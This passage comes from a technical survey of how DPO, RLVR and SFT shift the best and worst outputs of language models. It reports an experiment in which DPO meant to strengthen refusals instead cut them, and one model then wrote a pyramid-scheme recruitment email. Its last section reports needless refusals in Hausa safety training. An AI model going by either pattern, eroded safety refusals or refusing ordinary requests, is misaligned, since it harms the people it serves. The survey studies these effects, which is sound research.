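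Razin and colleagues use the model's last layer to explain where the probability goes. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$. Each token $z$ has its own vector $\mathbf{W}_z$, and its logit is the inner product of $\mathbf{W}_z$ and $\mathbf{h}$. To widen the gap between a chosen and a rejected token, DPO moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y_w} - \mathbf{W}_{y_l}$. This also raises the logit of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

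Suppose each token's vector were a single number measuring how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The direction from "Never" to "No" is −1. A small move $\varepsilon$ in this direction lowers the logit of "Never" by $2\varepsilon$ and that of "No" by $\varepsilon$, and raises that of "Yes" by $\varepsilon$. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both. In reality, training also changes the token vectors, which pushes the chosen token up. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token setting the chosen token can't lose probability if $\mathbf{h}$ stays fixed, which fits the earlier examples with independent logits.

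For longer answers, they derive a similarity score for a preference pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $\mathbf{H}_w$ is the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions of the chosen answer and $\mathbf{H}_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle \mathbf{H}_w, \mathbf{H}_l \rangle - \|\mathbf{H}_w\|^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. A higher score means that the model represents the answers more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula is a simplification that replaces many coefficients, about 69% of them positive, with 1.

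CHES still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Chosen answers lost more log-probability in higher-scoring groups and gained some in the lowest-scoring ones. Earlier work had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other as a warning sign, but that number didn't predict the loss. CHES tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, so Razin and colleagues filtered data with a version that corrects for length.

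### Training to refuse, and refusing less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and sampled two answers per prompt from each model. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked the preferred answer. Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals.

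| | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before DPO | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Refusal rate after DPO | 54.8% | 33.4% |
| Change in chosen answers' average log-probability: | | |
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an added SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The refusal rates are for the training prompts, and rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Llama's non-refusal rate rose from about 26% to 67%, although every mixed pair had favored the refusal. When asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama refused in both samples before training but wrote the email afterwards.

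This is the clearest evidence that a contrastive loss can worsen the lower tail it is supposed to improve. It may overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the highest learning rate that kept training stable. The dataset was also small, with about 370 training prompts per model.

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Pairs of two refusals, or of two harmful answers, tended to have higher scores than mixed pairs. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also worked, but the rates dropped again beyond that. DPO also worked when each pair contrasted a human-labeled refusal with a human-labeled harmful answer, both from a varied set of other models. The chosen answers gained probability in that case, though the learning rate was five times lower.

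Discarding 85% of a preference dataset leaves much less data to train on. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue, but argues that pairs with similar answers can contain useful information even if they are unsuitable for a DPO-style loss.

### Why on-policy pairs help, and when they don't

If the rejected answers are the model's own samples, squeezing should be weaker, because sampled tokens tend to be likely ones. A standard identity makes this more precise:

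$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = 0$$

To first order, lowering the probability of random samples from the current model changes nothing on average. Rejected answers aren't random because they lost a comparison, so the remaining effect comes from whatever distinguishes them from typical samples. With off-policy answers, the effects don't cancel this way, and part of the effect is just to sharpen the distribution. The benefit of sampling from the current model fades during training unless developers draw new samples.

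Ren and Sutherland argue that this helps explain why on-policy preference training often works better, but their DPO experiments used off-policy pairs. The refusal experiment used on-policy pairs and the training still backfired, which makes it a serious counterexample. A model that mostly refuses will mostly produce pairs of refusals, which are likely under the model but also very similar. On-policy sampling can therefore worsen the displacement caused by similar pairs, even though it reduces the displacement caused by unlikely responses.

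Cai and colleagues found that a smaller model's wrong programs made better rejected answers than the trained model's own. This also fits Razin and colleagues' account better than Ren and Sutherland's. To train a model to refuse, a reasonable compromise would be to sample many answers to each prompt from the model and, when they include both a refusal and a harmful answer, pair the two.

### When displacement is harmless

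Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, because DPO has improved many chat models despite it. The chosen answer is only the better of two, so a model improves if it moves probability from that answer to a better one. A model almost never repeats a long answer word for word, so a fall in the chosen answer's probability matters only if answers of the same kind also become rarer.

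The refusal experiment shows that the chosen answer's probability can be a poor guide to a model's behavior. After training on the filtered pairs, the models gave the chosen refusals much lower log-probability but refused more often, presumably in different words. Adding an SFT term raised the log-probability of the chosen refusals, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering. Someone comparing the methods only by the chosen answers' log-probability would have picked the SFT term, whereas sampling and grading new answers would have shown that filtering worked better.

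### Remedies and their results

Researchers have tried to limit displacement by changing the loss, the data, or the training that comes before DPO. They mostly report average performance, so their results show whether a remedy helps overall but not which tail it changes.

Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers likely enough that lowering their probability during DPO causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained only on chosen answers, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After two more epochs, it won 67% and 54%.

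A more common remedy is the added SFT term on the chosen answer. With a large enough weight, this term keeps that answer's probability from falling, and in the refusal experiment it stopped the drop in refusals. But according to *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024), methods with such a term do poorly on popular chat benchmarks. In the paper's own tests on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 60.4% after DPO and 49.1% after SLiC-HF, a contrastive method with an SFT term. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the SFT term may not explain the gap.

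DPO-Shift weakens the push on the rejected answer instead. In the notation used earlier, Yang and colleagues replace the gap $h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$ with

$$h_\theta(y_w) - f\,h_\theta(y_l), \qquad 0 < f < 1$$

For about 71% of UltraFeedback pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected answer was calculated to lower that of the chosen answer too, so a smaller $f$ should protect the chosen answer. With $f = 0.95$, the typical probability of a token in held-out chosen answers was about 22%, compared with 5% after DPO. However, a smaller $f$ makes the model less reliable at separating chosen from rejected answers. When $f$ was raised to 1.05, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

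The gains in answer quality were small. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings for each model, including some that changed $f$ during training. Seven settings beat DPO for Llama, and three did for Qwen 2-7B. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the best of 16 settings could beat DPO partly by luck.

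Mao and colleagues remove the pairwise comparison. They note that when a loss directly lowers a token's log-probability, the gradient on its logit has size $1 - p$, which grows as the token becomes less likely. DPO normally limits this effect by giving a pair less weight as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards grows. But if the answers differ by only a token or two, as in many mathematics pairs, the gap stays small, so the gradient stays large.

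Their bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss makes the push fade for each token separately. When a rejected token's probability $p$ falls below its value $p_{\text{ref}}$ in the reference model, the push becomes

$$p \cdot \frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}$$

before a correction for answer length. For a token that starts at 20%, the push is 0.8 at first and 0.08 once the token has fallen to 2%. The direct loss would by then be pushing with a strength of 0.98. Mouiche and Bahi's gated version of DPO follows the same logic.

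Mao and colleagues compared BNF with DPO on Arena-Hard and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, before | 33.9% | 19.2% | 54.9% |
| Arena-Hard, DPO | 60.4% | 29.8% | 77.3% |
| Arena-Hard, BNF | 54.8% | 35.2% | 77.5% |
| GSM8K, before | 78.5% | 42.7% | 87.9% |
| GSM8K, DPO | 70.5% | 42.2% | 88.5% |
| GSM8K, BNF | 77.0% | 39.7% | 88.0% |

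On Llama, BNF avoided most of the damage that DPO did to mathematics but gained less in chat. On Mistral, BNF did worse than DPO in mathematics but better in chat, and on Gemma the two methods were practically equal. BNF can also learn from answers individually labeled good or bad, without pairs. When Mao and colleagues hid one answer of every pair, Llama still reached 49.3% on Arena-Hard and scored 80.1% on GSM8K, slightly higher than before training.

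## Tests on problems with checkable answers

For mathematics problems and logic puzzles, a program can compare each answer with the known solution. This removes most judge error and makes it practical to test hundreds of attempts per problem, so the most detailed evidence on how training changes a model's best and worst results comes from these tasks.

Scoring answers as right or wrong also limits what the evidence can show, because each problem then has a single success rate. Training therefore can't improve one tail and worsen the other on the same problem, though averages over different problems can still show one tail improving and the other worsening.

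Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, and the average chance of four right answers in a row rises from 3% to 33%. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. These averages suggest that the lower tail improved and the upper tail worsened, but wrong answers also became more common on the second problem.

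### Counting distinct solutions

Matsutani and colleagues counted how many different solutions a model finds, rather than measuring only its success rate. They used published models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At each size they compared a Qwen2.5 base model, a version trained with RLVR, a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and a version trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. Each model made 256 attempts at every problem from three American mathematics contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023), at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers measured how many short strings of characters each pair of solutions shared and grouped similar solutions, keeping right and wrong ones separate.

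Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, whether it started from the base model or from the SFT model. It also removed some distinct right solutions. SFT added right solutions but kept many wrong ones. The pattern held on programming problems, with a different similarity measure, and with stricter or looser rules for merging solutions. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which gained distinct right solutions from reinforcement learning. This may be because a model that seldom succeeds has few right solutions to lose.

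The number of distinct wrong solutions can drop just because the model fails less often, even if its mistakes are as varied as before. For example, a model with 100 equally likely ways to go wrong will show about 87 of them in 200 failed attempts, but only about 45 in 60. Failing less often is an improvement in the lower tail, but pass@1 already measures it. The drop in distinct right solutions is more informative, because reinforcement learning made right answers more frequent, which by itself would have increased the count.

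The study is only indirect evidence for the tail claim. It used RLVR rather than DPO, and different teams had trained the models on different data, which Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for. The SFT models had also learned from a much stronger teacher, while the models trained with reinforcement learning alone had learned from their own attempts. In a follow-up, Matsutani and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter base model themselves on a small dataset with one answer per problem, and again found more distinct correct solutions. The effect therefore doesn't depend on seeing several answers to each problem. But the answers in this dataset also came from a stronger model, so the follow-up can't separate the effect of the SFT loss from that of the teacher.

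Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, tested the same 7-billion-parameter base and SFT models, along with a version of the SFT model trained further with reinforcement learning. Each model made 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. SFT raised pass@k well above the base model's, but reinforcement learning didn't raise it further. After each training step, the model solved some problems that it had previously failed in all 640 attempts, but no longer solved some others. More problems went unsolved after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone.

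Both steps also reduced the variety of final answers, and reinforcement learning reduced it more. This is compatible with the many distinct solutions that Matsutani and colleagues found after SFT, because a model can write very different solutions that lead to the same number. Deng and colleagues found that SFT, but not reinforcement learning, increased the number of plausible next tokens.

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 640 random guesses would include the right one 47% of the time. Deng and colleagues read a sample of outputs and found valid reasoning behind most right answers. Still, a model whose answers vary widely is more likely to guess correctly at least once than one that repeats the same wrong number. Some of the apparent loss in pass@k after reinforcement learning could therefore be a loss of lucky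 guesses.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

RLVR makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. To test these effects separately, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. They used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and sampled eight new answers per problem in each round of training. They then drew 256 answers to each test problem.

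| | Base model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, pass@1 | 63.2% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| MATH, pass@8 | 88.4% | 84.1% | 90.1% | 88.4% |
| MATH, pass@256 | 96.9% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 6.1% | 11.6% | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| AIME 2025, pass@8 | 17.9% | 18.6% | 24.1% | 24.0% |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
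| AMC 2023, pass@1 | 41.0% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 61.7% |
| AMC 2023, pass@8 | 78.9% | 77.5% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| AMC 2023, pass@256 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 100.0% | 97.5% |

Training only against wrong answers matched or beat the base model at every number of attempts. Training only on right answers raised pass@1 but fell behind the base model as attempts increased. Zhu and colleagues describe the drop as occurring beyond $k = 8$, but it came at $k = 4$ on MATH and $k = 8$ on AMC 2023. On AIME 2025, the base model and the model trained on right answers stayed within a point of each other from $k = 8$ to $k = 128$. The pass@256 scores on that contest amount to 14 of 30 problems solved by the base model, 13 after training on right answers and 16 after training against wrong ones. The MATH results are stronger evidence because AIME 2025 has so few problems.

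Pushing down wrong answers worked better than training on right answers alone for solving a problem at least once in many attempts. A simple version of the tail claim predicts the opposite. Training on right answers alone is a kind of imitation, so under that claim it should have done best when the model had many attempts, while pushing down wrong answers should have helped mainly with reliability.

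The result is also surprising mathematically. Let $P$ be the total probability of all right answers to a problem. The loss is $-P$ for training on right answers and $1 - P$ for training on wrong answers. The two differ only by a constant, so with unlimited samples their gradients would be identical. The difference between the two models must come from training on only a few sampled answers at a time and from how the software turns those samples into updates.

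Chance in sampling can make training favor one correct method over another that is just as good. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A or method B, both correct, with probability 45% each, and gives a wrong answer with probability 10%. If training samples A and raises its probability with a step of size 1, A goes to 67% and B drops to 25%. A is then more likely to be sampled in the next round, so the gap tends to widen. If training instead samples the wrong answer and lowers its probability with the same step size, A and B both rise to 48.6%. A model that stops using B on its training problems may also fail to use it on a test problem that only B can solve.

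Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument using the gradient for one token. If a sampled token belongs to a wrong answer, a training step lowers its logit in proportion to $\pi_y(1 - \pi_y)$, where $\pi_y$ is the model's probability for that token. Apart from the extra factor $\pi_y$, this is the same downward push that produces the squeezing effect, but the effect is weaker here because the model has just written the wrong answers itself. When $\pi_y$ is close to 1, as it often is for ordinary grammar, the update is tiny, so training does little damage to general language skills. Training on a problem stops once all eight attempts succeed, because there are no wrong answers left to push down. Training on right answers would continue to concentrate probability on whichever solutions the model happened to sample.

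Measurements during training fit this explanation. The model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, stayed close to the base model's when training used only wrong answers. It fell quickly when training used only right answers, and more gradually with GRPO, which uses both.

DPO on a fixed dataset lacks some of these safeguards, because it can keep lowering the probability of answers that the model rarely writes. So even though training on wrong answers has worked in RLVR, DPO may not preserve good answers when it lowers the probability of rejected ones.

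Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. Training on wrong answers brought it to 94.0% pass@1 and 98.0% pass@64 on MATH, close to the 94.5% and 97.8% it reached before this training with thinking switched on. Training on right answers didn't improve the model and made it worse on MATH and AMC 2023. The model already had the ability, but its usual way of answering without thinking didn't use it, and rewarding those answers made the model favor that approach even more.

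Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone. Including right answers at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline and gave the best or nearly the best results at most values of $k$. All the experiments used Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics before this kind of training. A model with less prior knowledge might have fewer good alternatives to receive the probability taken from wrong answers.

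### Whose right answers the model learns from

Matsutani and colleagues found that training on right answers added new solutions, while Zhu and colleagues found that it made the model lose solutions. The main difference is that the answers came from DeepSeek-R1 in the first study and from the model itself in the second. Both are imitation, but they have opposite effects on pass@k at large $k$, so the evidence fits the upper-tail half of the claim only when the examples come from a better source than the model itself.

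However, training a model on its own right answers doesn't always narrow its output the most. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In rejection fine-tuning, a model samples answers, discards the wrong ones and imitates the rest. The two methods differed clearly in pass@1 but not in pass@8 or pass@32. Among right solutions to the same problem, 44% of three-word sequences were unique after GRPO and 51% after rejection fine-tuning, so GRPO left less variety even though it also makes wrong answers less likely.

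These numbers come from only two training runs per method, and varied wording isn't the same as varied reasoning. Still, the result conflicts with the idea that learning from right answers is what reduces diversity. One possible reason is that rejection fine-tuning usually imitates a fixed set of answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues sampled new answers throughout training, which lets an early advantage for one solution grow.

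### The dispute over pass@k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue and colleagues, started the debate over whether RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent and doesn't teach new ones. Later studies mostly confirm the decline at large $k$ but differ on its cause and whether it is avoidable.

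Part of the explanation is that RLVR can only reward what the model samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem with no right attempts gives training no successful reasoning to reinforce. The model most needs new methods on these problems. Meanwhile, the sharpening from easier problems can wipe out rare solutions to hard ones. As its title indicates, the paper presents a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems, as a way past this limit.

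Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but reject the conclusion that nothing new is learned. Their argument starts from how pass@k responds to the success rate $p$ on one problem:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\Bigl[1 - (1-p)^k\Bigr] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Increasing $p$ from 0.1% to 0.2% raises pass@256 from 23% to 40%. But if $p is already one in eight, pass@256 is practically 100%, so increasing $p$ further has almost no effect on it. RLVR typically samples eight answers per problem. Chen and colleagues argue that if even one of the eight is correct, more training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still sharpens the model and can harm its performance elsewhere.

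The argument is slightly too strong, since one success in eight attempts can be luck. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it has a 4% chance of solving it at least once in eight, and its pass@256 on that problem is only 72%. But the argument holds for most problems with a success.

To test it, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% after five epochs to 77% at the end, but its accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. Over the same period, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 64% of the training weight, up from 16%. Most of the narrowing in this period therefore brought almost no gain in accuracy, and stopping earlier would have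 avoided it.

They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems that had been solvable no longer were, so the total fell. An overall decline in pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. Some of the changes in both directions will be due to chance, because a problem with a very low success rate may be solved in one set of 256 attempts and not in the next.

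When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. When all eight attempts are wrong, training can only make the sampled answers less likely. The experiment therefore supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that making wrong answers less likely can increase the number of problems a model solves at least once.

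*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains the gains and losses problem by problem. RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is already right, and does harm when that answer is wrong but the model sometimes finds the right one. Repeated attempts are most useful on the second kind of problem, because a program that checks the answers can pick out the rare success. The paper's method gives these problems special protection, and most of its advantage over ordinary RLVR came from not losing problems that the base model could solve. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

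*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the model's internals and concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing the final output probabilities, not the model's internal representations of reasoning errors. This is closer to the view of Yue and colleagues. However, the conclusion is only about arithmetic, and a model could still solve new problems by combining existing skills more reliably.

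The dispute bears on the tail claim because RLVR pushes down bad answers as well as rewarding good ones, and it often lowers pass@k at large $k$, which reflects the upper tail. Experiments that separate the two pushes suggest that the decline comes more from repeatedly rewarding answers the model already gives often, and from training too long on problems it can already solve, than from pushing down bad answers.

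### DPO compared directly with imitation

The studies above all use reinforcement learning, but *Sequent-Prover* compares SFT with DPO. Its models answer questions by writing small logic programs, running them in the Z3 solver, and revising them after seeing the results. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, produced the training examples. SFT trained the models to imitate attempts that reached the right answer with a sound program. DPO then trained the SFT models to prefer those attempts over failed ones and over ones that reached the right answer with a weak program. The team tested three model sizes on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem.

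| | Average accuracy | At least one of four right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| After SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| After SFT and DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9 billion parameters, base | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| After SFT | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| After SFT and DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| 27 billion parameters, base | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
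| After SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| After SFT and DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

DPO raised the share of problems solved in all four attempts by 1.1 to 2.5 points at every model size and barely changed the share solved at least once. Taken alone, this fits the tail claim. In the smallest model, however, SFT had already raised the all-four share by 25 points, ten times as much as DPO added, so imitating good attempts was the main source of reliability there. In the largest model, SFT slightly reduced reliability and DPO more than reversed the loss.

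The size of DPO's gain is also uncertain. In a direct comparison averaged over benchmarks, DPO raised the share of problems with all four answers correct by only 0.8 points in the smallest model.

The number of problems solved at least once changed little, partly because the models already solved nearly all of them after SFT. The smallest model failed all four attempts on 33 of the 7,254 problems after SFT, and DPO cut that number by about half, to 16. The share of problems with at least one wrong answer in four fell by about a quarter, from 10.8% to 8.3%. Relative to the room for improvement, DPO helped at least as much with problems the SFT model had failed on all four attempts. At 9 billion parameters, the DPO model solved 13 problems that the SFT model missed and missed 8 that the SFT model solved. At 27 billion, it solved 7 that the SFT model missed and lost none.

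The DPO models had also received more training than the SFT models, which alone might have made them more consistent. To check, *Sequent-Prover* gave another copy of the smallest SFT model more SFT, using the same amount of computation as DPO. It compared the results on five hard benchmarks of 200 problems each, where scores were far below the maximum.

| | Average accuracy | At least one of four right | All four right |
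|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |

Further SFT improved reliability as much as DPO did, but it lowered the share of problems solved at least once, and DPO did better on that measure. This is the reverse of the tail claim, and it comes from the study's fairest comparison of the two losses. However, the 1.8-point difference is only 18 problems in one pair of training runs, so it is weak evidence that DPO is better for the upper tail. Because both methods improved reliability equally, a gain in consistency after DPO isn't necessarily due to the contrastive loss.

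The choice of rejected answers may matter as much as the choice of loss. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematics solutions that look sound but end in a wrong answer. They then ran DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning, using these solutions as the rejected answers and each model's own correct solutions as the chosen ones. This was the only strategy they tried for using wrong answers that improved all three models' average scores. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about 2%.

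This seems to contradict Cai and colleagues' finding that near misses make poor rejected answers for code, but their near misses came from the model being trained, while Di and colleagues' convincing errors came from a separate model. In both studies, another model's mistakes worked better than ordinary samples of wrong answers. Di and colleagues report only average accuracy, so their results don't show whether better rejected answers help more with reliability or with problems the model rarely solves.

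A second direct comparison also provides little evidence that DPO's distinctive benefit is consistency. In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to help solve logic formulas whose variables are true or false. The model picks a variable, software splits the formula into one case where that variable is true and one where it is false, and a conventional solver works on each case. SFT imitated a teacher's choices, while DPO used pairs of choices ranked by how much they simplified the formula. Each version made five runs over 100 test formulas.

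| | Average solved per run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.8 | 46 | 1.9 |
| DPO only | 41.8 | 47 | 1.3 |
| SFT only | 46.0 | 51 | 2.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 47.4 | 53 | 0.9 |

SFT accounted for most of the improvement in the number of formulas solved at least once, as expected under the tail claim. Erata and colleagues also found that SFT, not DPO, made the model's first choices more varied, so different runs solved different formulas. DPO without SFT slightly lowered the average number of formulas solved per run. After SFT, DPO added 1.4 formulas per run and two to the total solved at least once, which is too few to rule out chance.

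After DPO, the total number of formulas solved varied less between runs, but the model was no more likely to repeat its success on a given formula. It solved an average of 47.4 formulas per run, which makes 237 successes in five runs, spread over 53 formulas, or 4.47 successes per formula. The figure was 4.51 for SFT alone and 4.65 for the base model.

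## Tests on open-ended answers and refusals

In tests of open-ended answers, responses are judged by a reward model, a language model or a person, because no program can check whether an essay is good or a refusal is tactful. The quality of these answers can vary by degrees, so training could improve one end of the quality distribution for a prompt and worsen the other.

An ideal test would train copies of one model with SFT and DPO on the same data, sample many answers to each prompt, and report both best-of-n and worst-of-n scores. The closest comparisons found so far lack part of this design. Most take one answer per prompt or report only averages, and some train the two methods on different data. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the best and worst of n samples as training data, but judges the trained model by its win rate.

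### Score distributions from a small model

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, compared score distributions for versions of OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model from Meta. He trained one version with SFT on the chosen answers in a dataset of human preferences, one with DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and one with SFT followed by DPO. Each version answered 50 ordinary requests and 50 that contained the word "kill", "murder" or "rape", and a reward model scored the answers. Pant counted an answer to an ordinary request as helpful if it scored above −2, and an answer to a request with one of those words as harmless if it scored at least −3.

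| | Base | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers | 22% | 56% | 46% | 66% |
| Average score, ordinary requests | −2.89 | −1.32 | −2.35 | −1.15 |
| Harmless answers | 42% | 48% | 36% | 44% |
| Average score, violent requests | −3.60 | −3.52 | −3.58 | −3.68 |

Adding DPO after SFT made more answers helpful but slightly fewer harmless. If DPO mainly removed bad answers, it should instead have helped most with the violent requests. According to the abstract, the combined model was best on every metric, but SFT alone did better on harmlessness. That difference is only two answers out of 50 (4 points), and a share near 50% measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points.

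Pant's box plots show the widest spread of scores for the base model and much tighter distributions after SFT, with or without DPO. DPO alone left more spread than SFT did. The base model's scores may have varied more partly because it sometimes gave empty or irrelevant answers, which score very low. Imitation can remove such answers by teaching a model to respond to the request, so it can improve the lower tail without training the model against bad examples.

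The plots show only the spread between prompts, not the tails over repeated samples, because Pant turned off random sampling and each model gave one fixed answer per prompt. The training also favored SFT, which updated all the weights for two epochs, while DPO ran for one epoch with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For many pairs in the harmlessness data, Pant could hardly tell which answer was supposed to be better.

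### What DPO adds after SFT

*Sequent-Prover* found only small gains from adding DPO to SFT on logic problems, and other comparisons have found the same. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), assessors compared answers to 148 prompts from a baseline model, an SFT version and a version with SFT and DPO. They could also call a tie or say that both answers failed. The DPO version won 28.0% of its comparisons with the SFT version and lost fewer, so at least 44% ended in a tie or a double failure. Its lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.166) after the analysis accounted for several assessors judging the same answers.

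The rate at which both answers failed is this study's closest measure of the lower tail. When assessors compared the DPO version with the baseline, they said both had failed in 18.8% of judgments, a higher rate than when they compared the SFT version with the baseline. The study attributes such failures to prompts that neither trained version handled well, so DPO did not fix SFT's failures on those prompts.

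*Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) proposes a preference method based on ranking answers across languages, and plots the rewards of favored and unfavored answers separately. For favored answers, adding DPO to SFT hardly changed the reward distribution, but the ranking method shifted it upward. For unfavored answers, DPO and the ranking method had similar effects. Standard DPO therefore did little for good answers, as the tail claim predicts, but another way of learning from preferences improved them. The plots group answers by whether they were favored, so they don't show the best and worst of many samples for one prompt.

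In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), a model trained with SFT on 951 good answers scored 7.29 on MT-Bench. A model trained on 1,871 good and bad answers with KTO, a preference method that doesn't need paired answers, scored 7.50. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey formatting instructions, the SFT model scored 55.0 and the KTO model scored 57.3. SFT changed all the weights and KTO used LoRA, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, a limitation noted in the paper. Both benchmarks report averages, so the scores don't show whether KTO's bad examples mainly reduced bad answers.

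### Needless refusals and broken Hausa

DPO can reduce one kind of bad answer while another becomes more common. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, found this pattern in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 prompts and answer pairs from an English safety dataset and had people correct 3,000 of them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on the better answers from either the corrected examples or all 10,000, then applied DPO to each SFT model.

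Google's Gemini rated the replies to 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. The fluency score below is the share of high-quality replies plus half the share of medium-quality ones. The helpfulness score is the share of helpful replies plus half the share of partly helpful ones.

| | Needless refusals | Helpfulness, harmless prompts | Fluency, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
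| SFT, corrected data | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

With the corrected data, DPO cut needless refusals from 40.5% to 11.0%, but the share of low-quality replies to harmful prompts rose from 68% to about 95%. Whether the lower tail improved depends on which failure matters more to the user. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model to refuse fluently, while DPO taught it when to refuse.

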